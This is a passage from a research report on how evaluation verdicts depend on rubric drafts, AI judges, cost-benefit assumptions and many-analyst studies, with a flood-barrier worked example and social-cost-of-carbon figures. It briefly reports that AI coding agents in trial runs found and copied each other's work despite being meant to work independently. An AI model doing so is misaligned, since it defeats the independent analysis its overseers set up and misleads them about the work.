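When A and B really differ, the average difference is 8 between drafts by the same model and 405 between drafts by different models, so the share is 98 percent. When A and B both average 40 percent, drafts by the same model differ by more (200) than drafts by different models (133), so there is no sign of a stable difference. Three drafts from each model are too few for a precise estimate, but more are easy to generate. The same comparison works for the scores the drafts give each option, or for the proportion of criteria that appear in one draft but not another.

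A model at temperature zero writes almost the same draft every time, but that draft may still depend on trivial details of the prompt. Rerunning the same prompt hides this noise, so the wording of the brief should also vary slightly between runs.

If stable differences remain, repeating the test with the same fact sheet for every drafter shows which differences came from missing knowledge. The rest may reflect values or mere habits, such as always adding a criterion about clear presentation.

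No study in this section used the whole control, but several used parts of it. The closest is *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to handle tools safely. GPT-5.1 wrote five separate sets of rubrics, and their scores differed from one another by a weighted average of 0.120. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed by 0.115 from those of a version revised by people. Running the model again changed the scores about as much as human revision did. However, the revised rubrics were generally stricter, and a consistent shift matters more than random variation of the same size. All the rubrics also had the same four dimensions, so the drafts could not differ in which broad concerns they included.

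*RubricRM* (2026) measures how much one model's rubrics for judging images vary from run to run. Repeated rubrics for the same instruction had a similarity of 0.76 for generating images and 0.80 for editing them, compared with 0.60 and 0.65 for different instructions of the same type. Matched criteria differed in weight by 0.10 to 0.11. If those weights are shares of the total, a difference of ten percentage points could decide a close vote on the barrier. A council that saw a difference this large between two models would need repeated drafts before treating it as a disagreement.

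Different drafts sometimes do equally well. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reran its procedure for deriving rubrics five times, each time with a different sample of human preferences. The rubrics differed, but their accuracy on four benchmarks had a standard deviation below half a percentage point. They may still have given different verdicts, because two rubrics that are each right on 80 of 100 pairs can disagree on as many as 40 if they fail on different pairs.

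Random variation in scoring seems to be small when the criteria are narrow. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 scored code five times against the same yes-or-no criteria. Its answers varied on 2 percent of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 percent of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. If this holds elsewhere, most of the noise in a comparison of yes-or-no rubrics would come from drafting, and repeated drafts would be the right way to measure it.

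### Raising agreement between judges

In October 2026, Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* tested editing rubrics to make AI judges agree, using five judges that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim split existing rubrics into smaller criteria and found those on which the judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote those criteria, using the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples on which all the judges had agreed. As a control, the model rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

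On a set of news summaries that experts had already rated, the results were:

| Rubric | Agreement between the judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The first measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The second is the rank correlation between the judges' average score and the experts'. Rewriting the disputed criteria produced a clear increase in agreement among the judges but no detectable increase in their correlation with the experts. The small differences in the last column could be due to chance. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either measure.

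Han and Kim explain that the model rewriting a criterion has no access to the meaning people had in mind. Suppose some judges interpret "affordable" as fitting this year's budget and others as cheap over the barrier's lifetime. A rewrite that specifies this year's budget ends the disagreement, even if the townspeople meant the lifetime cost. Models also share errors, so the judges' agreement after the rewrite does not show that the chosen meaning is right.

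The experiment used one rubric with several judges, but the danger is at least as great with several drafts, because an editor who merges them until no conflict remains can settle a question of value without anyone noticing. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. In the case of the barrier, people in the town could also explain what they meant or write their own criteria.

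### When scores hide a difference

Two rubrics can also differ far more than their scores suggest, because a judge may not follow either closely. In September 2026, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues used a language model to reverse the meaning of a criterion for each of 1,000 medical conversations (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8 percent of the responses written by one model and 32.2 percent of those written by another.

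Most of the unchanged verdicts were failures. For the first model's responses, the judge found both the original criterion and its reverse unmet in 82 percent of cases. Some of these verdicts may be correct. If one criterion requires the right dose and its reverse requires a wrong dose, a response that mentions no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand to check that the meaning was reversed, but they don't report how many pairs had criteria that a response could fail together.

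In a second test, the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that did not. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 38 percent of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 18 percent. This suggests that the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was weak, as expected of a small model from 2024. The percentages are little evidence of how current systems would perform.

Newer judges respond much better to a change of rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, and 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Almost all of them changed in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. But moving an exception elsewhere in the policy, without changing its meaning, also changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts.

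Recent models still occasionally make the same kind of mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a case in which the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied a criterion under which a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the response asked them and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

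Judges can also ignore the priorities in a rubric. Pan and colleagues found that judges without step-by-step reasoning settled conflicts between criteria by majority, although the rubric contained no such rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that identified that both responses had failed an essential requirement, then counted how many criteria each had met. If one draft treats downstream harm as a veto and another treats it as one criterion among five, a judge that counts criteria may reach the same verdict with both drafts.

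Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two drafts agree. A town can test its judge beforehand by asking it about a claim and its opposite. This check can also expose shared errors. If the judge rejects both the claim that the barrier raises the water level downstream and the claim that it doesn't, the town can't tell from its scores whether two drafts differ on that point.

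## Changing the baseline, the time horizon and whose interests count

Comparing drafts can expose only the choices on which they differ. A shared brief or shared training data can give every draft the same default, such as counting only the town's residents or only 20 years of effects. The comparison would then show no disagreement about whose interests count or the time horizon, even though either choice can reverse the verdict.

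The remedy is to deliberately change the baseline, the time horizon and whose interests count, even when the drafts agree on them. Every evaluation compares its option with something, counts effects over some period and counts somebody's interests, so an evaluator always knows that these choices exist and can look for alternatives. An evaluator can't do the same with a criterion that no one has thought of.

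### Eight results from the same facts

The barrier costs 100 million. It prevents 6 million a year of damage in the town, 2 million of which the repairs would prevent anyway, and it causes 1.6 million a year of damage downstream. If a million counts the same in every year, the net benefit in millions is

$$N = T\,(6 - 2b - 1.6s) - 100$$

Here $T$ is the number of years, $b$ is the baseline (1 if the comparison includes the repairs, 0 if it assumes no action at all), and $s$ is standing (1 if the people downstream count, 0 if they don't).

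| Baseline | Who counts | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Town only | +20 | +140 |
| No action | Town and downstream | −12 | +76 |
| Repairs | Town only | −20 | +60 |
| Repairs | Town and downstream | −52 | −4 |

Four results favor the barrier and four oppose it, even though everyone agrees on the facts. Statisticians use a similar grid, called a multiverse analysis, to see how much a finding depends on how they analyze the data.

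The method also works for rubrics without monetary amounts, but it takes more effort because someone has to rewrite the affected criteria ("pays for itself within 20 years" becomes "within 40 years") and score the options again. Scoring the original rubric twice shows how many answers change even when the criteria stay the same.

### Reading the grid

Averaging the four results under each alternative shows which choice moves the result most. The 40-year results average 68 and the 20-year results average −16. Half the difference is 42, and its square, 1,764, is the horizon's contribution to the eight results' total variance of 3,404.

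| Choice | Averages under the two alternatives | Half the difference, squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 68 and −16 | 1,764 | 52% |
| Baseline | 56 and −4 | 900 | 26% |
| Standing | 50 and 2 | 576 | 17% |
| Interactions | | 164 | 5% |

Choices interact when the effect of one depends on another. Counting the people downstream lowers the result by 32 million with a 20-year time horizon but by 64 million with a 40-year one.

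These shares depend on the alternatives in the grid. With horizons of 20 and 60 years, the horizon's share would be 68 percent. The shares also measure how far the numbers move, not how often the verdict changes. Changing any one of the baseline, the horizon or standing while holding the other two fixed reverses the verdict in two of four cases, so by that measure all three matter equally.

Break-even horizons are often more useful to a council than shares. They show how long the barrier must last before it repays its cost:

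- 16.7 years against no action, counting only the town
- 22.7 years against no action, counting the people downstream
- 25 years against the repairs, counting only the town
- 41.7 years against the repairs, counting the people downstream

Council members who can't agree on a horizon of 20 or 40 years may still agree that the barrier will last at least 25.

Many sensitivity analyses change one assumption at a time, which can miss reversals. Suppose the town's consultant starts from the most favorable result, +140. Shortening the horizon gives +20, including the repairs gives +60, and counting the people downstream gives +76. The consultant could truthfully report that the result stays positive when any one of these assumptions changes. Yet any two of the changes together make it negative (−20, −12 or −4).

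The share of positive results depends on which combinations are included, so four out of eight should not be read as a 50 percent chance that the barrier is worthwhile. If someone adds a 60-year horizon, all four new results are positive and the count becomes eight out of twelve. If they add a 10-year horizon instead, it becomes four out of twelve, although the river and the barrier are the same in both cases. A count could serve as a probability only if someone had reason to think every combination equally likely to be right, and it is unclear what that would mean for a choice such as whether to include the neighbors' interests.

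### How long the barrier lasts and how much later years count

The choice of time horizon depends partly on facts an engineer can estimate, such as how long the barrier will last. It also depends on how much damage in the fortieth year should count today, which is a value judgment rather than an engineering question.

If the barrier lasts 40 years, a 20-year horizon gives full weight to damage prevented in year 20 and none to damage prevented in year 21. Few people would defend that as a view about the future. It is clearer to set the horizon to the barrier's expected life and express the value judgment as a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate $r$, a steady yearly benefit lasting $T$ years is worth as much as

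$$A = \frac{1-(1+r)^{-T}}{r}$$

years of that benefit at full value. At 3 percent, 40 years count as 23.1. Multiplying the yearly benefits by 23.1 instead of 40 gives these results:

| Baseline | Who counts | 40 years, no discounting | 40 years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Town only | +140 | +38.7 |
| No action | Town and downstream | +76 | +1.7 |
| Repairs | Town only | +60 | −7.5 |
| Repairs | Town and downstream | −4 | −44.5 |

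The discount rate has a factual part of its own. A common formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

The growth rate $g$ is a forecast of how much richer people will become. The other two numbers mostly reflect values: $\rho$ is how much less a benefit counts just because it comes later, and $\eta$ is how much less an extra dollar counts when it goes to someone richer. If $\rho$ is 1 percent, $\eta$ is 1 and $g$ is 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent. Two people can therefore both use 3 percent while disagreeing about values and growth, if those disagreements cancel out.

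Some economists prefer to infer the discount rate from people's behavior. *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which American military personnel choosing between compensation packages acted as if they discounted at 10 to 54 percent a year. The paper itself recommends only 3 and 5 percent. Behavior is relevant when the same people pay now and benefit later. It is weaker evidence about what rate to use for the barrier, because many of the people the barrier will protect in forty years are not making any choice today. At 10 percent, a million in damage to their homes then would count as about 22,000 now.

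### Who has standing

Whittington and MacRae noted that people can have standing in several ways. They can take part in the decision, or an analyst can count their preferences. If they can't express preferences, the analyst can count their welfare, or someone they did not choose can represent them. For example, a farmer downstream could speak at a hearing, while people who will be born there in thirty years would need a representative. Whittington and MacRae thought that bringing in other experts, or having experts work with political bodies, would settle only some cases.

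Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that the implications of the method's own value assumptions help decide whose preferences count. He added that the method is useful only as far as people generally accept those assumptions.

A rule for adding up gains and losses does not specify whose to count. In *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, Gayer and Viscusi (2014) observe that more recent work tends to look outside the method for an answer, to a society's ethical consensus and especially to legal rights. Most people agree, for instance, that a jobs program should not have to count the lost income of thieves who give up stealing. But a 1981 evaluation of the Job Corps, an American training program, counted the drop in stolen property as a cost to criminals.

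Boardman and colleagues divide standing into three questions. "Where" sets the boundary, which for the barrier could be the town, the river basin or the country. "Who" covers people inside the boundary whose standing is in dispute, such as undocumented residents. "What" covers which preferences count, including moral ones. Suppose some townspeople would pay to avoid flooding their neighbors downstream. An evaluation that counts only the town could include the downstream damage, but only to the extent that the townspeople care about it.

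Gayer and Viscusi favor counting the citizens of the jurisdiction that pays for a policy. If a town's spending also helps people elsewhere, a higher level of government can give the town a reason to count them by contributing a grant. They cite a 1989 American ban on asbestos products, for which regulators left out the costs to Canada. A federal court later held that the law did not require regulators to consider people outside the country.

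This rule is reasonable when outsiders would receive a benefit for free. It is harder to defend for the barrier, which would cause flood damage to people downstream who would have no vote and no compensation. The council also has an interest in leaving those people out of the count, so an authority responsible for the whole river would be a better judge of whether to include them.

Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought economists could properly examine the consequences of value judgments they don't share. They read him as leaving the choice among those judgments to society. An analyst can use the grid in the same way, computing every row without endorsing any and leaving the choice among them to society.

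Law can narrow the choice of whose interests count before it becomes a political decision. Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* points to the UN climate convention, which commits the United States to cooperate with other countries, and to an American environmental statute that calls each generation a trustee for the next. The Supreme Court has held the trustee provision unenforceable, but the provision still indicates what Congress wanted.

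Standing need not be all or nothing. Gayer and Viscusi suggest reporting effects on outsiders separately, perhaps with partial weights. If a million of damage downstream counts as a fraction $\theta$ of a million in the town, the 40-year result against the repairs, without discounting, is

$$N = 60 - 64\,\theta$$

This is positive unless $\theta$ exceeds about 0.94, so someone who gives the neighbors half weight and someone who gives them none can agree on the verdict in this case, though not at every horizon or discount rate.

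### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to value climate effects when assessing rules for cars, power plants and appliances. It is the best real example for this section because successive administrations openly changed whose damages counted and how they discounted future damages, and published the results.

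GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, compared federal estimates from before and after 2017. Both sets came from the same economic models, but the earlier set counted damage worldwide and the later one counted only damage within the United States. At a 3 percent discount rate, the estimated cost of a ton emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7. The later set also used a 7 percent rate, which lowered the figure to about $1, according to congressional testimony by the economist Michael Greenstone (2019).

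The government went back to counting worldwide damage in 2021, at first using the same older models. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted newer models and lower discount rates. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the results.

| Models | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Cost of a ton emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used until 2023 | World | 3% | $51 |
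| Used until 2023 | United States | 3% | $7 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2.5% | $120 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2% | $190 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 1.5% | $340 |

Only comparisons between rows from the same models isolate the effect of a structuring choice. Standing, or whose interests count, changes the older figure by a factor of about seven, and a one-percentage-point change in the discount rate changes the newer figure by a factor of 2.8. EPA also used three damage functions, equations that convert warming into economic loss. At a given discount rate, the highest of the three estimates was only 9 to 19 percent above the lowest. Fraas and colleagues use this contrast to show how strongly value judgments affect the estimates.

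Factual assumptions matter too. *National social cost of carbon* (2025) held the value parameters fixed and tried a wider set of published damage functions in a single-sector model, and the worldwide figure ranged from $1.1 to $189.2 per ton. EPA's three damage functions gave similar answers partly because they were a small selection. How important values appear therefore depends on which factual assumptions an analyst includes, just as the shares in the barrier grid depend on its time horizons.

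The domestic figure also mixes values with facts. Someone may decide that only Americans count and still not know how much of the damage Americans will suffer. Gayer and Viscusi put the American share of the benefits from cutting emissions at 7 to 10 percent using one model, but at 23 percent if it matches the country's share of the world economy. An article in the environmental economics magazine Resources criticized the domestic estimate for leaving out damage that spreads between regions and the chance that other countries would cut emissions in return, which would benefit Americans. Both belong in the estimate even if only Americans count.

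### The official position in 2025 and 2026

The United States no longer has an official figure. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the estimates. In May 2025, Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law requires agencies to consider emissions, they are to do the minimum and count only domestic effects, unless the law demands more. Any dollar estimates must follow the government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, as far as the law permits.

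Clark's reason is that the uncertainties are too great, and that putting a very uncertain figure beside firmer ones would mislead the public. That is a fair objection to using a single number, but an effect with no dollar value counts as zero when an agency adds up costs and benefits, an estimate that few climate economists would defend. A range, or a separate line beside the total, would address Clark's concern without counting the effect as zero.

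EPA's treatment of vehicle emissions shows what the omission can do. In 2024 the agency adopted stricter standards for cars and trucks, and in February 2026 it repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA's analyses found net benefits both times:

| EPA decision | Change in emissions, 2027 to 2055 | Net benefit at a 3% rate |
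|---|---|---|
| 2024 standards, cars and medium-duty vehicles | −7,200 million tons | $2,000 billion |
| 2024 standards, heavy trucks | −1,025 million tons | $280 billion |
| 2026 repeal | +8,300 million tons | −$180 billion to +$920 billion |

The analyses nearly agree on emissions but differ in what they count. The 2024 analyses put a dollar value on climate damage and on the health effects of other pollutants, while the 2026 analysis did neither. EPA also changed factual assumptions, for example about tax credits and drivers' willingness to buy electric cars, so the change in what was counted does not fully explain the reversal.

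The range in the last row comes from four EPA estimates. The agency used two fuel price forecasts and calculated results under each, with and without fuel costs after the first two and a half years. Vehicles keep burning fuel after that, so the cut-off is a choice about what to count. Three of the results were positive. President Trump announced savings of $1.3 trillion, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found costs in the same official analysis ranging from hundreds of billions to more than $1.4 trillion.

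A rough break-even price shows how much the missing climate figure matters. Dividing the most favorable result, $920 billion, by 8.3 billion tons gives about $111 per ton. In that scenario, the repeal still comes out ahead at $7 or $51 a ton but loses more than $650 billion at $190. This calculation treats all the emissions as if they happened at once and ignores differences between dollar years, so it is too rough to settle a case close to $111.

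EPA (2026) officially justified the repeal by concluding that it has no legal authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to climate change, not by relying on any of these figures. The social cost of carbon is still cited outside the federal government. In October 2026, Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that a state governor's new energy plan refers to it.

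### Schooling for disabled students

Between 1949 and 1980, every American state required public schools to educate disabled children. *The Short- and Long-Term Impacts of Expanding Public Education for Disabled Students* (Caron, 2025) compared people who were different ages when their state's law took effect. The laws increased schooling for disabled people by up to 0.23 years. They also raised the education and incomes of other students, probably in part because school districts eventually spent about 15 percent more per student.

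Caron then asked whether the laws paid for themselves. Her measure divides the beneficiaries' gain by the government's net cost, which is its spending minus extra tax revenue and savings. If the government gets back more than it spends, the ratio is infinite by convention.

At a 3 percent discount rate, the extra schooling cost $3,868 per student, and the government got back about $9,200, nearly all of it in taxes from people without disabilities. The laws paid for themselves at any rate below about 6.2 percent. At 7.3 percent they did not, but each net dollar of public money still produced $13.20 of benefits. Raising the rate from 3 to 7.3 percent therefore changes whether the laws paid for themselves, but not whether their benefits exceeded their costs. An evaluator who reports a reversal should say which question it affects.

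Caron also ran the analysis counting only disabled people, since the laws existed mainly for them. On that count, the laws no longer paid for themselves, but they returned $7.87 for each dollar of net cost.

Changing who has standing also requires deciding whether to keep the costs and revenues connected with the people who no longer count, and that result depends on the decision. Caron's calculation leaves out the taxes that other students later paid. The government received those taxes whether or not the evaluation counts the taxpayers' own gains, and if they are included, the laws pay for themselves again. The calculation also compares the benefits to each disabled person with the average extra spending per student. Disabled people are 6.2 percent of the population in her data. If all the extra spending counts as a cost of helping them, it comes to about $62,000 per disabled person, and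 the return falls to roughly 22 cents per dollar.

Caron warns against concluding that the laws were worthwhile only because they helped other students. Her calculation puts no dollar value on the largest benefits to disabled people, such as independence and a place in the community. Her estimate of their income gains was also small and statistically uncertain.

### Which alternatives to admit

One objection is that some assumption can overturn almost any verdict. For example, no bridge is worth building if only its first year counts, and almost any dam can be justified over a thousand years. If the grid includes every possible assumption, the verdict will always turn out to depend on the assumptions, which gives anyone who dislikes a verdict an excuse to ignore it.

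The grid is informative only if its alternatives are ones that people could reasonably adopt. Five rules keep out most of the others:

1. Fix the list before anyone computes a result.
2. Drop alternatives that contradict established facts.
3. Admit a value judgment only if someone will defend it with a reason that they would also accept in other cases.
4. Apply each alternative to costs and benefits alike, and to every option.
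5. Combine only alternatives that make sense together.

The third rule matters most, because a builder who proposes a 100-year horizon for the barrier must also accept it for the marsh and for a competitor's next project. Laws, official practice and the stated views of affected people are good evidence that someone seriously holds a position. Canada, for example, adopted the earlier American method for carbon, which counted worldwide damage and used a 3 percent discount rate, so worldwide standing has support in official practice as well as in philosophy.

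Surveys of experts can help set a range for discount rates. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compares published estimates of the social cost of carbon with such surveys and finds that the estimates assume too much impatience. In one comparison, this impatience lowers the median estimate by $21 per ton of carbon, or about $6 per ton of carbon dioxide. Evidence on another part of the discount rate, however, would lower the estimates. Experts deserve deference about growth and about what a given rate implies. Their answers about how much future people matter show which views are respectable but do not rule out others.

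Applying an alternative consistently is difficult. As Legal Planet points out, an analysis that counted only American welfare would have to exclude a regulation's costs to foreign investors and customers, and include climate damage to Americans who live or invest abroad. Dropping foreign benefits but keeping foreign costs biases the result against regulation. The last rule excludes combinations such as the 7 percent rate in the 2017 carbon estimates, if the article in Resources is right that this rate does not fit the models' results.

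Official guidance is a good first source for the list, but it changes. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and focused on effects within the United States. The 2023 version used a rate that started at 2 percent and fell to 1.1 percent for effects in the late 2160s, the National Law Review reported. It also included global effects in some cases, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). Clark's memorandum returned to the 2003 version for greenhouse gases.

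Expert review did not prevent these swings. Nine reviewers commented on the 2023 draft, and one of them reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most opposed its changes to discounting and scope. The government made those changes anyway. Fraas and colleagues recommend publishing both the domestic and the global carbon figures, partly so that an analysis stays useful when the administration changes. The grid should follow the same advice, so that a new council that rejects its predecessor's choice does not have to redo the calculation.

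The people who want a particular verdict should not control the list. A workable arrangement is to let anyone affected by the decision propose an alternative, and to let a person with no stake reject it only for breaking one of the rules, with a written reason. The people downstream could then put their own losses into the grid, even if the council later decides not to count those losses. Someone still has to decide whom the decision affects, so this does not fully avoid the problem of standing. But a mistake at this stage does little harm, because an unnecessary row adds only a little arithmetic. This arrangement does not settle who should approve the row that finally counts.

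Applying the rules to the barrier shrinks the grid considerably. The town has already paid for the repairs, so the no-action baseline will not occur, and four of the eight results drop out. If engineers expect the barrier to last 40 years, the two remaining 20-year results drop out too. That leaves +60 million if only the town counts and −4 million if the people downstream count too. Discounting lowers both, and the town-only result turns negative at a rate of about 2.5 percent.

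With a 40-year life, the barrier therefore passes only if the town counts just its own residents and discounts the future by less than about 2.5 percent a year. If it lasts 60 years, it passes for the town even at 3 percent, by about 11 million, so its supporters can still challenge the engineers' estimate of its life, which deserves a second opinion.

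## What happens when many analysts study the same data

A grid like the barrier's contains only choices that someone has listed. Researchers in several fields have instead given many analysts the same data and question, let each decide how to answer it, and compared the results. These many-analyst studies are the largest tests of giving one question to separate people or models, and in some of them the researchers traced the disagreement to particular choices.

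Studies in which many analysts work on the same data resemble the safeguard but don't test it directly. The analysts carry out the analysis as well as planning it, so two results can also differ because somebody made a mistake. Most of the choices concern statistical methods, and some methods are better than others.

### Human teams

In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for these players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of other players (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*). In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about the quality of markets. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the spread between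 those teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis.

A third group of 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates pointed in both directions. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022) reports that no two teams made the same major decisions. The organizers tried to catalog every decision, but the decisions they cataloged explained less than 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates. Expertise and prior beliefs also explained little. These results suggest that not every disagreement can be traced to its cause. With so many decisions and only 73 teams, most combinations of decisions probably occurred just once, which makes their effects hard to detect.

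Analysts who study the same data often get different results. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 published studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. Most still supported the original's main claim, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results*, and findings from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies.

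### Choices of method and choices of value

Some analytical choices have an answer that an expert can defend from statistical theory. Suppose a law changes in ten regions with a million residents in total. Since the law varies only between regions, the residents are not a million independent tests of it. Treating them as if they were is a mistake, whatever the analyst's values.

Other choices determine what the question means. Gao and Xiao give the example of whether an online platform's strategy increases fairness. Analysts can measure fairness in several ways, and they can't use the data to determine which sense of fairness matters. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two districts, and 80 from the first and 40 from the second would repay. If the bank approves exactly those who would repay, it is fair in the sense that every reliable applicant gets a loan, but unfair in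 the sense that one district gets twice as many loans.

Many choices fall between these cases. For example, an analyst can measure immigration as the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. Choosing between them is not in itself a value judgment, but the two measures tend to give different answers, so an analyst with strong political views may prefer one without noticing why.

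### 150 AI analysts

Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the finance study with 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two Claude models. Each agent received ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and tested whether six features of the market had changed. The researchers isolated the agents because, in trial runs, agents had found and copied each other's work.

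| What the agents measured | Range of the middle half of estimates (percentage points a year) | Most influential choice | Share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized gap | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
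| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Effect of trades on prices | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that counted dollars found that volume grew by about 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both can be right, since the dollar value of trading can rise while fewer shares change hands if prices rise enough. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one report would have had no reason to doubt the direction of its estimate.

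For three of the six features, the most influential choice accounted for only 14 to 21 percent of the variation, so it had no simple explanation. Some disagreements between drafts have no simple explanation either.

The choices depended heavily on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation (how far past price changes predict later ones), while all the agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume in shares. A user who consulted only those agents would have seen near agreement and might not have learned that measuring it in dollars reverses the answer.

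The Claude agents also used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58 percent of the human finance teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next. This may be partly because the instructions called for an average change per year, which suggests a trend line.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the 73-team immigration task to newer agents and found no such narrowing. OpenAI's Codex matched the methodological diversity of human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. But more models do not guarantee a wider range of ideas. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs and almost never used the main alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. AI analysts are evidently not always narrower than people, but anyone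 who relies on them should check how varied their methods are on the particular task.

### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would converge on a best method. Two AI reviewers criticized each report, and the agent revised it. In response, 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11 percent on every hypothesis. The revisions moved 28 percent of the estimates toward the median and 36 percent away from it.

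In the last round, every agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. Among agents that came to measure the same thing, the spread now fell by 80 to 99 percent. Seventy-one percent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio that the top reports used. For trading volume, 87 percent of the agents counting dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those counting shares switched to dollars.

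If a good argument for one measure had convinced the agents, most would have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely copying, and the volume result is hard to explain otherwise. For the safeguard, this is the best evidence that AI drafters should finish their own drafts before they see an example draft, even a good one.

### Listing the choices first

A researcher can also list the defensible alternatives in advance and run a multiverse analysis, as in the barrier grid, rather than wait for analysts to make different choices. A specification curve sorts the resulting estimates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one. For the flood barrier, the curve would run from −52 to +140 million, and the marks would show that three of the four negative results use the 20-year horizon.

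Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that does this for published papers. After one agent has reproduced the paper's main result, the system works in four steps:

1. An agent lists the choices a competent researcher would face, with all plausible alternatives for each.
2. A second agent rates every alternative as valid, questionable or invalid. It also fixes the test of statistical significance before anyone has computed an estimate.
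3. A third agent runs the combinations.
4. A fourth agent checks the code, and nobody uses the results until every serious error has been fixed or answered.

An alternative counts as valid if it measures what the paper's claim is about, suits the study's design statistically and does not duplicate another alternative. For ten papers from a leading management journal, the system listed 1,857 alternatives and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. It rated the authors' own main choice invalid in three of the papers.

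The system found 10 to 28 choices per paper. Because 28 choices with only two alternatives each would give 268 million combinations, it tests combinations of only the four to eight choices that the second agent rates most important and holds the others at a default. It can miss a reversal if those ratings are wrong.

The fourth step proved necessary, because reviewers found five errors bad enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labeled an invalid procedure a randomization test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers.

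### Ten published papers

The table shows how many combinations agreed with each paper's conclusion. Papers D and F each had two main results.

| Paper | Same direction as published | Same direction and statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% |
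| F, second analysis | 68% | 20% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

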